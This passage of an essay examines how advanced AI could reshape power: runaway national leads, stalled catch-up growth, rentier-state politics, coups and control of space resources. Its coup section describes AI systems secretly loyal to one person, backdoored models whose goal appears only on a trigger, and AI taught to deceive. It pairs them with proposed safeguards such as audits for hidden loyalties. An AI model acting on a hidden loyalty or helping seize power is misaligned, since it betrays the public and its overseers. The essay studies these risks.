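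These percentages depend on the range Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. With that range, a lead in AI quality reinforced itself in about five-eighths of all runs, and in 96% of the runs with a 100-fold gap. By a rough calculation, nearly 80% of the runs with a self-reinforcing lead reached that gap, compared with 5 or 6% of the others. Someone who thought such leads unlikely would therefore get a much lower overall figure from the same model. The top of the range comes from forecasts of how much automated research would speed up software, combined with an assumption that the leader would keep a quarter of its gain after others copied it. Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree about that fraction.

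Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. Strong measures to deny the leader chips, supplies and room to expand prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of cases without a self-feeding lead, but in only 12% of cases with one. Limiting the leader's sales in other countries was much less effective. Acting earlier helped, particularly against a self-feeding lead, where strong denial could then succeed about a quarter of the time.

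The model leaves out alliances and political responses, and it assumes that AI does what its owners want. It also keeps the rate of copying constant however wide the gap becomes. Sytsma notes that if followers copied faster when they had more to copy, some gaps that grow forever in the model would instead become very large but stable. Even so, the model gives a reason to watch whether each improvement in the leader's AI makes the next one come sooner for the leader than for everyone else.

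### The end of catch-up growth

For most poor countries, the question is whether they will keep gaining on the rich ones. Underused labour has been an advantage for them, because a country whose workers have few machines can import existing equipment and methods, and each new machine adds a lot to what a worker can produce. *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence* (Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian, 2021) found that poorer countries had been slowly catching up since the mid-1990s, mainly because they were growing faster and more steadily than before. In January 2026, however, the same three economists published *We Were Wrong About Convergence*, so the catch-up may have been weaker than it looked even before AI had much effect.

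Trammell and Patel argue that full automation would stop poorer countries from catching up with richer ones. Once machines no longer need workers, a large workforce would no longer help a country grow faster. Incomes per person would stay roughly in proportion to the capital per person that each country started with. If one country had ten times as much capital per person as another and both reinvested at the same rate, the first would remain ten times as rich.

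Natural resources would help a few countries. American firms are already building data centres in the Gulf states because of the region's oil. But resources account for only a small part of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in developing countries, including about half of South Africa's.

Automation would also make it easier to put a factory in a poor country. A robot factory would not need trained workers, so it could go wherever land was cheap, the sun was strong and taxes were low. A country that hosted such factories might have a very high output per person while most of the income went to owners abroad. Its people would gain mainly through taxes and rents, and if these were too high, the owners could build the next factory elsewhere.

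Even without permanent divergence, countries that automate late could lose a lot of income. A 2026 estimate covers the 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China. In its central case, the leading economies take 15 years to automate almost everything and then grow by 18% a year, while poorer countries follow the same path ten years later. After 25 years, people in the poorer countries have about a fifth of the income they would have had without the delay. Ten years of growth at 18% multiplies income about fivefold, so most of the loss comes from the missed decade. Each year cut from the delay would be worth about $42.6 trillion, more than a third of the world's present annual output.

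Low wages are one reason to expect poor countries to adopt robots later. A robot that costs $50,000 a year saves money if it replaces a worker in Seattle who earns $65,000, but not one in Malawi's capital, Lilongwe, who earns $2,000. The robot's cost would have to fall 25-fold to match the Lilongwe wage, which would take about 14 years if costs halved every three years. Poor countries also pay more to borrow and often lack reliable electricity. But they received the internet only about six years after rich countries did.

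The estimate may be too pessimistic if AI supplies the engineers and managers that poor countries lack. It may also be too optimistic, because it rests on the assumption that every country eventually makes the same transition. In 1800, income per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's. Today it is about a twenty-fifth, although Malians have had two centuries to adopt British machines. In either case, the loss is relative to a much richer possible future. Malians are better off than in 1800, and people in countries that automate late could be far better off than they are now.

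### Middle powers

Countries such as Germany, Japan and Canada have advanced economies but no company that makes the most capable AI. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, Anton Leicht argues that these middle powers could become comfortable but irrelevant. They would still produce good machines and suits, but their exports would buy a shrinking share of a fast-growing world economy, and they would have little power to refuse what the countries leading in AI wanted.

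His evidence includes several American restrictions in 2026. In April Anthropic released a new model, Claude Mythos 5, to a short list of organisations, all in the United States, and the US government intervened when the company wanted to add more. By late May a few American firms had used the best model for two months before anyone else. The government later used its export-control powers in a dispute with Anthropic, effectively cutting off global access to another model, Claude Fable 5. These cases show that the United States can keep AI from its allies as well as its rivals, so a united bloc like the one Davidson imagines looks less certain.

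A two-month lag matters little at today's pace of growth, but if output doubled every year, it would leave a country about 11% behind. Leicht points out that the lag could matter more where AI systems compete directly, as in financial trading or cyberattacks, because a defence that is good enough against AI from a few months ago may fail against the latest systems.

He warns middle powers against trying to become self-sufficient. A government that made its companies use weaker local AI would raise their costs and then have to protect them from foreign competitors. The protection would spread from one industry to the next. Taiwan and South Korea once protected young industries successfully, but they were growing faster than the countries they meant to compete with. A protected European economy would grow more slowly than the leaders and find it harder each year to reopen.

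Other countries could also build a competitive model together. Leicht estimates that this would cost about $500 billion over four years for a group that might include the EU, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia. They could afford it, since that is less than half a percent of their combined output. But they would need about three million advanced chips, mostly from the American company Nvidia, and the United States could block the sale. Leicht thinks the project probably won't happen.

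Leicht would rather have middle powers make themselves hard to replace. They could host data centres for American companies in return for guaranteed access to the best models. They could also keep hold of things that AI makes more valuable, such as ASML's machines, South Korea's memory chips and the factories of Germany and Japan, since somebody has to make the medicines and robots that AI designs. This strategy would work best in the early years of an industrial expansion, when the leader needed existing factories most. Self-replicating industry could eventually build its own factories. Leicht accepts that no such position lasts forever, but he hopes it would earn enough to pay for the next one.

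Leicht also gives reasons to doubt his own warning. Some benefits would spread whatever governments did, and life on the periphery would keep improving in absolute terms. He is unsure how much it matters to have the best AI rather than the second best. But he expects followers to fall further behind, because they cannot afford enough chips and because Chinese companies seem to be giving away fewer of their models. So far, though, the best open-weight models have been gaining on the closed ones.

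### Would authoritarian states build faster?

On the Forethought podcast, Davidson and MacAskill discussed whether authoritarian governments might have a structural advantage in building up automated industry, and whether such a country could reach human-level AI after its rivals but still become the dominant industrial power. Trammell discussed a similar question in a March 2026 episode of Forethought's *ForeCast*.

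An authoritarian country could plausibly outgrow the rest. Its government can clear land and issue permits without much argument. It can also order companies not to sell technology abroad, which is the kind of coordination Davidson thinks a leading country would need. Most importantly, it can hold down consumption and put the rest of its output into more machines. Suppose a network of factories produces half its own value each year. A country that reinvests 80% of that output grows by 40% a year, while one that reinvests 50% grows by 25%. If they start out equal, the first has about three times as much industry after ten years.

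Regulation may slow democracies' growth less than this suggests. In another Forethought podcast, Damon Binder used input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, to estimate how fast an economy could copy itself if labour were free. He found a doubling time of roughly a year, even with conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. His method includes the mines and power stations that estimates based on manufacturing alone leave out. He also argues that competition makes it hard for any country to keep choosing slow growth, so democracies would probably loosen their rules if a rival pulled ahead.

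An authoritarian state would also begin with disadvantages. China has a huge manufacturing base, but the United States and its allies have more than half of world output and control much of the supply of advanced chips. Forced investment can also go into the wrong things. The Soviet Union industrialised quickly under Stalin by keeping consumption low, but by the 1970s its growth had slowed badly, partly because planners kept paying for factories whose products few people wanted. AI might make better plans, but their success would still depend on officials reporting honestly and rulers accepting unwelcome advice.

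The difference in reinvestment is harder to dismiss, because a democracy could match it only by asking its own people to consume less. The sacrifice might not last long. In the example, if people in the first country kept receiving 20% of output and people in the second 50%, the first population would receive more in absolute terms after about eight years, because its economy would have grown much faster. But the first population would depend on its rulers to keep providing its 20%, whereas the second could vote to keep its 50%.

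## Whether rulers would still need their populations

A population that votes to keep half of its country's output will get it only if its rulers respect the vote. Rulers have usually had reason to take notice of the people they govern, because they needed things only those people could supply.

Rulers have needed their populations to work, because a country whose farmers and miners stop working soon has nothing for its rulers to spend. They have needed taxes, which in rich countries come largely from wages. According to Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, taxes on employment supplied just over 67% of American government revenue in 2024 and 46% of British. They have needed soldiers and police to carry out orders, and officials to run the rest of the state. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff and at least 170,000 informers in a population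 of 16 million, or about one person in 60. Rulers have also needed consent. Even East Germany could not watch everybody, and most people pay their taxes and obey the law without anyone forcing them.

People whose work a ruler needs can refuse to do it. In December 2024 South Korea's elected president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament. Many of the soldiers moved slowly and avoided using force. Enough members of parliament got inside to vote against the decree, and Yoon withdrew it about six hours after announcing it. Robots that obeyed only the president could have kept those members out.

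### From need to rights

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain democracy as a concession to people who might otherwise revolt. In the simplest version of their model, the rich receive a fraction *θ* of national income, and a revolution would destroy a fraction *μ* of that income for good. After a revolution the poor would share whatever was left, so revolt pays if

*θ* > *μ*

If the rich receive 60% of a country's income and a revolution would destroy 30% of that income, the poor could revolt and share the remaining 70% instead of their current 40%. The rich could promise to be more generous, but they might break the promise once the threat of revolution had passed. Giving poor people the vote makes the promise believable, because they can then set taxes themselves.

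Acemoglu and Robinson think industrialisation made this bargain easier. Crowds in cities and men in mass armies were more dangerous than scattered peasants. Factory owners also gained from educated workers and had less to fear from voters than landlords did, because a factory is harder to divide up than an estate.

Automation would make revolt more tempting and less likely to succeed. The simple model assumes that a revolt always succeeds. Suppose instead that it may fail, and that failure leaves the poor with nothing. When they receive 40% of income, as in the example, they need a 57% chance of success to make revolt worthwhile. If automation cut their share to 5%, a 7% chance would be enough. The same arithmetic gives the smallest share that would keep the peace:

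share needed = chance of success × (1 − *μ*)

A government that could defeat 99 revolts out of 100 would have to give the population only 0.7% of output. Real people do not weigh rebellion this coldly, and many would accept less because they did not want to die. But the result is close to the 1 or 2% of output that the population receives in the opening scenario.

Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), is about the supporters a leader needs. The selectorate is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it that the leader cannot do without. Suppose a leader has $1 billion to spend on staying in power. If the leader needs 1,000 generals and party bosses, each can get $1 million. If the leader needs ten million voters, each can get only $100, so the leader does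 better to spend the money on a hospital that is worth $500 to each of them and that everyone else can use too.

Robot soldiers and AI officials could shrink the coalition a dictator needs to stay in power to a handful of people. In a democracy, the size of that coalition depends on who can vote, not on who works. Selectorate theory therefore implies that voters who produce nothing can still get hospitals, as long as their votes decide who governs.

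In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage give a reason to doubt how much votes achieve alone. They compared 20 countries over two centuries and found that taxes on the rich rose most with the mass armies of the world wars, not with the spread of the vote. The top US federal income tax rate rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918. Governments were sending millions of ordinary men to fight while some of the rich made money from the war, and many people thought the rich should make a matching sacrifice. Countries that did not raise mass armies increased their top rates much less. Armies that rely on missiles and drones need fewer soldiers, so this argument for taxing the rich had weakened well before AI. But Scheve and Stasavage studied top tax rates, and democracies also greatly expanded pensions and health care in peacetime.

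### AI revenue and oil revenue

A rentier state lives mainly on rents, such as oil revenue, and has little need to tax its people's work. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) argue that AI could put governments and companies everywhere in a similar position. A government that depends on taxes from productive people has a reason to build schools, roads and honest courts. If its revenue comes from AI, that spending no longer brings a return. They extend the argument to jobs that people might prefer humans to do. Parents may always want human teachers, for example, but that preference will not keep teachers employed if nobody with money has a reason to fund the school.

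Drago and Laine expect AI to reduce rulers' need for their populations more than oil does. Oil runs out, which gives even Saudi Arabia a reason to develop other industries, while AI keeps improving. Oil states also still need people in their ministries and armies. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money as a warning sign. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

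Drago and Laine give too much weight to returns on investment as a reason for governments to care about people. Rich democracies spend around 8% of GDP on public pensions, although few pensioners will repay the money through work. Pensioners do vote, which Drago and Laine accept as a second reason. But today's pensioners also have working children who would otherwise have to support them, and most paid taxes for decades. A population that had never worked would be in a weaker position.

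Ben Garfinkel, whose 2021 argument Trammell and Patel discuss, suspects that democracy may be temporary. States have existed for about 5,000 years, and nearly all have been dictatorships. Democracy has been common for only about 200 years, and trends of that length have often reversed, as democracy did in ancient Greece. If industrialisation made elites willing to accept democracy, automation could remove their reasons for doing so. Strikes and resistance to conscription would achieve nothing. Elites would also have more to fear from elections, because most voters would depend on welfare and have good reason to demand a large part of the owners' wealth.

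The historical average is weak evidence, since mass literacy was also rare for nearly all of those 5,000 years and few people expect it to disappear. The argument from automation is more persuasive because it identifies a cause. But it assumes that elites accepted democracy mainly out of self-interest, and Garfinkel himself doubts that this explains every case.

### What happened in oil states

Oman and Equatorial Guinea show how differently rentier states can treat their people. Both were very poor in the 1970s, and from 1995 to 2014 each received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year in resource rents. Oman's sultan rapidly expanded public services, and deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's small circle kept most of the money, and child deaths fell only from 263 to 109 per thousand. Ferdinand Eibl and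 Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, attribute such differences to the threats rulers faced. Oman's sultan came to power during a rebellion and had to win people over. If fear of revolt made the difference, a ruler with robot soldiers would be more likely to behave like the president of Equatorial Guinea.

Statistical studies have tested whether oil also keeps countries undemocratic. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997, including a democracy score from 0 to 10 for each. After allowing for income, religion and earlier scores, he estimated that depending on oil as heavily as Angola or Kuwait lowered a state's score by about 1.5 points. Exports of food and other crops did not lower it. This fits the rentier theory, since farming employs many people and yields little rent. But when he compared each country only with itself at other times,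 the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant.

This weakness matters because a country with bad institutions might both stay undemocratic and develop little besides oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to rule out such explanations in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), using records going back to 1800. They plotted resource dependence against democracy in 53 countries. The two moved in opposite directions in only eight countries, moved together in 19, and showed no clear pattern in the other 26. In their main statistical model, covering 163 countries, more oil income went with slightly more democracy.

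Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, used the same data and reached a different conclusion. They objected that Haber and Menaldo had looked for a treatment's effect without a control group. The oil countries became more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil changed much more. Most of the two centuries also contained little relevant evidence, since no country produced even $100 of oil per person a year before 1918, and only four did in 1949.

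Foreign companies kept much of the profit until oil-producing governments took control of the industry. By one estimate, governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% in 1974. Andersen and Ross found that dictatorships with and without oil became democratic at almost the same rate between 1940 and 1980. After 1980, dictatorships without oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of those with it. The difference was fivefold when only countries with at least $500 of oil per person were counted as oil producers.

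Several later findings support the view that oil hinders democracy. Lall used statistical methods to fill gaps in the data and also found that oil hindered democracy only after the nationalisations of the 1970s. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015) describes research showing that part of Haber and Menaldo's analysis left out 51 dictatorships, including every oil-rich state that had never become democratic. *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov 2013) combined 246 estimates from earlier studies and found a meaningful negative link between oil and democracy that varied by region.

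Andersen and Ross admit they cannot prove the nationalisations caused the change. Many of the new democracies after 1980 were in Eastern Europe, where the collapse of Soviet power probably mattered far more than a lack of oil. The effect was also modest. They estimate that an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score by between 1 and 4.7 points out of 100 over five years, depending on when they assumed the change began. Oil explained only about 3% of the variation in the scores of oil producers after 1984. Andersen and Ross believe these figures are too low because they were averaged across dictatorships and democracies, and oil may have no overall effect in democracies.

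Taxes are probably part of the explanation. In a field experiment with 1,863 Indonesian villagers that Ross describes, a "taxation" treatment led people to monitor officials more closely, but a "windfall" treatment did not. People who received a dividend from AI companies and paid no tax might monitor their government less closely too. The evidence across countries is weaker, partly because many governments hide their oil revenue.

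Oil began to hinder democracy when governments took the rents from oil companies, and governments would have to do the same with AI companies to share the rents with the public. That could make everyone richer in an accountable state, but in a dictatorship it could mean that the ruler no longer needed anyone else's money.

The evidence from oil states is a limited guide to automation. Most studies find that oil helps dictatorships survive, but they disagree about whether it makes democracies more or less stable. The evidence is therefore a better reason to expect existing dictatorships to last than to expect the American or British political system to collapse. But every oil state has depended on human soldiers and officials, so these studies cannot show what would happen once a ruler no longer needed them.

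### Norway

Norway struck oil in 1969 and now has a public fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. According to VoxEU, an economics site, Norway, unlike most oil exporters, was already a full democracy long before the discoveries. Steinar Holden, an economist who has advised Norway's finance ministry, says the country also had capable officials, little corruption, working courts and a critical press. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after finding oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

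Institutions seem to matter for growth too. In *Institutions and the Resource Curse*, Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2006) found that resources raised national income where institutions rewarded production and lowered it where they rewarded grabbing. In *Cursed by Resources or Institutions?* (2006), they warned of a double curse in countries where resources also make bad institutions worse. Norway also had some luck. In *Impact of oil richness for the Norwegian economy*, they explain that the technical difficulty of offshore drilling encouraged Norwegians to develop useful skills.

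Norway's example is encouraging for countries that are already democracies when automation arrives, but being a democracy first doesn't guarantee remaining one. Venezuela had held free elections for almost two decades when it nationalised its oil in 1976, and its democracy broke down in this century. Norway's government has also always needed its people. Oil supplies less than a third of its revenue, most adults have jobs, and the country still conscripts soldiers. Norway's example therefore shows that good institutions can survive a large flow of rent, but not that they can survive after the population has lost every other kind of leverage.

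### Seizing power with AI

AI might also let a small group take power outright. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways this could happen, even in an established democracy. All three require AI better than the best human experts at tasks such as planning, persuasion, weapons design and cyberattacks.

A leader could openly replace people with AI that is loyal to him personally. A president, for example, might argue that military robots should obey him as commander-in-chief. If a rival power seemed threatening, the army might buy robots that followed both the law and the president without anyone settling which took priority. The president could later give them an illegal order. He would not have to automate the whole army, since a few battalions have often been enough for a coup when other units stayed out of it.

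Second, someone could give AI systems a hidden loyalty, so that they appeared to serve the army or the government but secretly served one person. These systems could pass that loyalty on to others they helped design. Senior people at an AI company would be best placed to do this. Researchers have built models whose goal stays hidden until a particular signal appears, although a plot on this scale would be much harder.

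Third, a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves. They might use it to find gaps in the constitution, run propaganda or break into military systems. If AI did all the work, there would also be no employees to expose the plan.

Replacing soldiers with robots takes years and happens in public, which gives courts and legislatures time to object. Plotters who secretly made AI loyal to themselves would not need public support, but they would have to trust AI they had taught to deceive, and leading developers already have trouble controlling their strongest models. Exclusive access to the most capable AI would not last long if rivals stayed only a few months behind.

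Davidson and his co-authors propose that AI should refuse to help with a coup and that independent experts should check it for hidden loyalties. They also propose that armed forces should buy AI from several suppliers, and that no one person should command enough of it to seize power. These rules would make a would-be dictator depend on many people again, as human armies do now. A determined leader could remove some of these safeguards first, but that would alert others to the danger. The best time to agree on the rules is before anyone knows who would benefit from breaking them.

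### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose their influence without anyone plotting to take it. People now steer governments and markets partly through deliberate acts such as voting, and partly because those systems cannot run without them. In the paper's scenario, ministers get better advice from AI, and tax offices that use it make fewer mistakes. Each step is legal and sensible, and an organisation that refuses may fall behind its competitors. Eventually AI drafts the laws, interprets them and helps write the reports meant to hold it to account. Elections continue, but voters and politicians decide little.

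A coup benefits whoever seizes power, but in gradual disempowerment even presidents and company leaders may end up following advice they cannot judge. Robots that put the law first could stop a coup, but not a slow loss of influence that broke no law. Kulveit and colleagues think the population might remain prosperous for a long time, or might eventually be unable to afford land, energy and food. They also say nobody has a convincing plan to prevent gradual disempowerment.

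A slow process leaves time to respond. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of this kind for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI, which people may well interrupt. Dorrell gives two examples from the United States. Hollywood writers won limits on the use of AI in 2023 after a strike of nearly five months, and dockworkers later won protection against fully automated equipment. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies which profit from automation will use some of the money to influence politics and public opinion. The two strikes also worked because studios and ports still needed the strikers, so people who want guarantees would do best to bargain for them early.

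### What could still give people a say

Trammell and Patel think trying to keep human labour scarce forever is hopeless, but they do not think democracy has to end when labour loses its value. They expect redistribution to become easier in some ways. High taxes can now discourage people from working or starting companies, but that would hardly matter if machines did both. Voters may also see inherited fortunes as less deserved than high salaries. But owners could still move their machines abroad to avoid tax, and taxing capital would slow growth.

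Automated policing would make taxes easier to collect for any ruler, including one who kept the money. It would help a government share the gains only if that government already wanted to. Trammell and Patel make their claim only for as long as democracy lasts.

Trammell and Patel also suggest that people can have power by being "sufficient for destruction" as well as by being necessary for production. Rulers may have to bargain with people they do not need if those people could do them enough harm, and AI may make it easier to cause harm. They want this power to be widely shared and large enough to win people a say in the laws, but not large enough to ruin the world. They compare the situation to exercise, since physical work once kept people fit, and now that fewer people do it, they go to the gym. Similarly, a society could deliberately maintain a balance of power that used to come from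 work.

Automated policing would threaten this kind of leverage the most. Protesters who blocked roads or power lines might get results at first, because a young industrial network would depend on long supply lines. Later, robots could quickly repair the damage, and new factories could stand in deserts or at sea, far from any crowd. Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance to detect nearly all serious threats to a ruler, and cheap drones to defeat armed uprisings. Very destructive weapons might still get past these defences, but they would give a few fanatics as much leverage as a peaceful majority, so most people would have good reason to support the surveillance.

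Existing voting rights are a more promising source of power. In Acemoglu and Robinson's account, elites gave people the vote only out of fear. In today's democracies, elites would have to take it away, against the resistance of courts, parties and officials who owe their positions to elections. Norway's experience suggests that this resistance can hold even when a government receives large rents. As Garfinkel argues, though, elites would have more reason to try to overcome it than they do now.

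Whether the vote survives automated policing depends mainly on whom the machines obey. If they obey whoever holds office, a president who loses an election can stay in power. If they put the law first, and courts and parliament can each order them to stop, they might protect elections better than human forces do, since nobody could bribe or frighten them. Legislators would have to settle this before the machines replaced the police and the army, because afterwards they would be asking a ruler to give up a force that already obeyed him.

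## Claiming resources in space

Even if the people controlling a self-replicating industry no longer needed the rest of the population, they would still need energy, and an industry that kept doubling would eventually need more than Earth can supply. The Sun radiates 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, of which Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion. A government or company that moved its factories into space could keep expanding long after rivals on the ground had reached the limits of Earth's energy supply.

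### How far industry could grow

People now use energy equal to about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Energy use would have to double a little over 13 times to match all of that sunlight. The Sun emits roughly 2 billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so matching its whole output would take about 31 more doublings.

| Growth in energy use | Doublings | At one every 30 years | At one a year | At one a month |
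|---|---|---|---|---|
| From today's level to all the sunlight reaching Earth | 13 | 400 years | 13 years | 13 months |
| From there to the Sun's whole output | 31 | 930 years | 31 years | 2 years 7 months |

The last column shows a calculation rather than a forecast. Machines in space could double every month only if they rarely had to travel far. Spacecraft take months to cross the inner solar system, and NASA's Messenger probe took more than six years to enter orbit around Mercury.

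Waste heat could push industry off Earth before sunlight ran short, because nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that fusion plants producing half as much power as the sunlight falling on Earth would warm the planet by tens of degrees. By a simple calculation that ignores changes in clouds and ice, plants producing 1% as much power as the sunlight, or about 100 times today's energy use, would add roughly 1°C, and plants producing 10% would add roughly 10°C. If energy use doubled every year, it would reach the 1% level in about seven years and the 10% level in about ten. Solar farms on Earth mostly avoid this problem, since the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway, but they take up land and sea.

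### Taking Mercury apart

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) give the classic calculation of how someone might capture the Sun's whole output. They assume that people will eventually be able to do anything nature does, and to automate any task they can do. Their design is a Dyson swarm, a huge number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Robots would completely dismantle Mercury for the material.

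The work begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. The collectors turn a third of the sunlight they catch into usable energy, and a tenth of that energy throws material off the planet. Half the material is good enough for new collectors, and it takes five years to make them and put them in place. On these assumptions Mercury is gone in 31 years and 85 days, and most of it disappears in the last four years. (The match with the 31 doublings above is a coincidence.)

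To grow from one square kilometre to a full swarm on this schedule, the collectors must double about 55 times, or once every seven months. On Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, each square kilometre of collectors could supply the energy to lift enough material for about 130 more every year, so energy hardly limits growth. But they don't calculate how fast the mining machines, smelters and launchers could multiply, and these would also have to double every seven months. If they doubled only once a year, building the swarm would take about 55 years.

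The six hours in the title are the time Armstrong and Sandberg calculate it would take, once the swarm is built and using all its power, to launch two probes at 80% of the speed of light towards each of about 760 million galaxies. Each probe would carry a 30-gram machine that could build copies of itself on arrival. Nobody knows how to make such a machine. With a 500-ton machine, the size of a cautious design from 1980, the launches would take 11,400 years.

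Collisions might also be hard to prevent in a complete swarm. Armstrong and Sandberg thought that small course corrections would be enough. Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025) describes more recent work by the astronomer Brian Lacki that is less reassuring. Collectors that cover every direction must cross one another's paths at very high speeds, and only a limited number of belts fit without crossing. But controllers would not need a complete swarm. A swarm that caught 1% of the Sun's output would collect 22 million times as much energy as reaches Earth, and would take about seven fewer doublings to build than a complete one.

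### What stands in the way

Launching solar collectors from Earth is still far too expensive to compete with solar panels on the ground. SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket cut the cost of reaching low orbit to about $2,700 per kilogram, from a historical average of $18,500. Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors weigh about 4 kilograms per square metre, so launching one square metre would cost more than $10,000. A square metre of ordinary solar panel costs less than $100. A collector in orbit would gather several times as much energy as a panel of the same area on the ground, but launching it would cost more than 100 times as much as the panel.

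Builders could avoid most of this cost by using material from the Moon. Escaping the Moon's gravity takes less than a twentieth of the energy per kilogram needed to escape Earth's, and because the Moon has no air, an electric launcher could throw material straight into space. But even SpaceX's lunar plan relies on chips from Earth, so its factories could multiply only as fast as Earth's chip plants supplied them. Asteroids contain plenty of metal but are harder to work with. NASA spent seven years and about $1 billion to bring back 122 grams of the asteroid Bennu.

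Machines in space also have no air or water to carry their heat away, so they must radiate it. A surface at 27°C sheds about 460 watts per square metre. A satellite using 150 kilowatts would need a two-sided radiator of at least 160 square metres, a little smaller than a tennis court. A radiator that size is awkward but possible. A full swarm at Mercury's distance would settle at around 360°C, too hot for today's chips, so its owners would have to put their computers farther from the Sun.

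### Temporary leads and permanent shares

In his paper for Forethought on outgrowing the world, Davidson considers how claiming resources in space could preserve a country's lead. Suppose better AI gives one country 90% of world output for a time. If everyone stays on Earth, technology eventually reaches its limits, the others catch up, and the leader's share shrinks. But if countries divide up the solar system in proportion to their output while the lead lasts, the leader gets 90% of the resources and keeps them even after the others copy its machines.

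The leading country might also claim a larger share of space resources than its share of world output. Davidson considers it plausible that a country with 60% of world output could take more than 90% of the solar system's resources, which would turn a modest lead into an almost total one, but he leaves the question open.

As on Earth, a head start is worth more the faster industry doubles, so speed could produce this result without force. A country whose machines set out a year before an equal rival's would claim two-thirds of the resources if both sides' machines doubled every year, 94% if they doubled every three months and 99.98% if they doubled every month. Small differences in speed also add up over many doublings. If two countries started together, and one's machines doubled every 12 months and the other's every 13, the faster country would have 84% of the total after 31 years.

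Preventing others from launching looks like a weaker method. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, reports that the company has launched more than 80% of all mass sent to orbit since 2023. The United States could keep its rivals off those rockets, but China builds its own, and stopping Chinese launches would mean attacking them. A blockade would also have to be nearly perfect, because a single seed of self-replicating industry that got through could grow.

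A first mover could also occupy the best sites. Some ridges near the Moon's south pole get sunlight most of the time and lie close to craters that probably hold ice. In certain orbits around Earth, satellites stay in almost constant sunlight. SpaceX already operates about two-thirds of the 14,000 or so active satellites, according to Scientific American's *SpaceX plans to launch one million satellites*. These places are scarce and would help a country start sooner, but holding a few ridges on the Moon would not stop others from collecting sunlight elsewhere in space.

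*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares a grab for space to the growth of Russia, which expanded its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better weapons, and still benefits from that land. Russia has about a tenth of the world's land but produces only around 2% of the world's output, because most of its land has few people or factories. Self-replicating industry would remove this constraint, since the machines could fill whatever territory their owners claimed.

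There are good reasons to expect a more even division. Other countries would see the launches and understand what they stood to lose, and a nuclear power that expected to end up with nothing would have strong reason to threaten war before it was too late. The leader would have little to gain by risking war, since even 60% of the Sun's output is over a billion times what Earth receives. Owners of neighbouring collectors would also have to agree on orbits to avoid wrecking each other's equipment. But a leader that wanted dominance more than energy might still risk war, or might promise to respect other countries' territory on Earth in the hope that they would not interfere.

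If industry in space doubled about once a year and rivals were a few months behind, each country's share of space resources would end up fairly close to its share of output. One country could claim nearly everything only if industry doubled much faster or its lead were several years. Even a proportional division would be bad for countries that were poor at the time, because their later growth on Earth could never make up for their small share of space.

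Claims beyond the solar system could last even longer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that star systems may be easier to defend than to attack, in which case whoever arrived first would keep them. The nearest stars are years away even at close to the speed of light, so control of the Sun's energy would probably come first and determine who could send probes to them.

### What the law settles

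The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is the main law on the subject, and all the major space powers are parties to it. Article II forbids countries from appropriating outer space, the Moon or other celestial bodies by claiming sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". Article VI makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space, so a state cannot easily get around the ban by letting a company make the claim.

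The treaty is unclear about who owns material that someone digs up. In 2015 the United States passed a law that lets its citizens own, use and sell resources they extract from asteroids or the Moon, while disclaiming sovereignty over the places they come from. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan later passed similar laws. Supporters compare this to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch but not the ocean.

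The Artemis Accords, which the United States and seven other countries signed in 2020, take the same view of extraction. They also provide for safety zones, which are areas around a site where countries should give notice and coordinate to avoid interfering with one another. The zones are supposed to be temporary and to leave others free access. The accords are not legally binding. About 60 countries had signed them by early 2026, but China and Russia had not.

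None of these rules was written with self-replicating industry in mind, and the fishing comparison fails if a company can extract an entire planet. A company could dismantle Mercury without ever claiming it. A swarm of solar collectors would occupy no land on any celestial body, but it would block sunlight from anyone farther out. The law also sets no limit on how much one owner may take and no formula for sharing the proceeds. The treaty states that countries should use space for the benefit of all but doesn't specify what they owe one another. The Moon Agreement of 1979 calls for equitable sharing, but no country that launches its own astronauts has joined it.

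The Outer Space Treaty is also hard to enforce. A country can leave it on one year's notice, and no court could force that country to give up a planet it had taken. Clear rules could still matter. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that if a country's attempt to take space resources exclusively for itself plainly broke international law, other countries would be more likely to intervene while they still could.

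### What companies and governments are building

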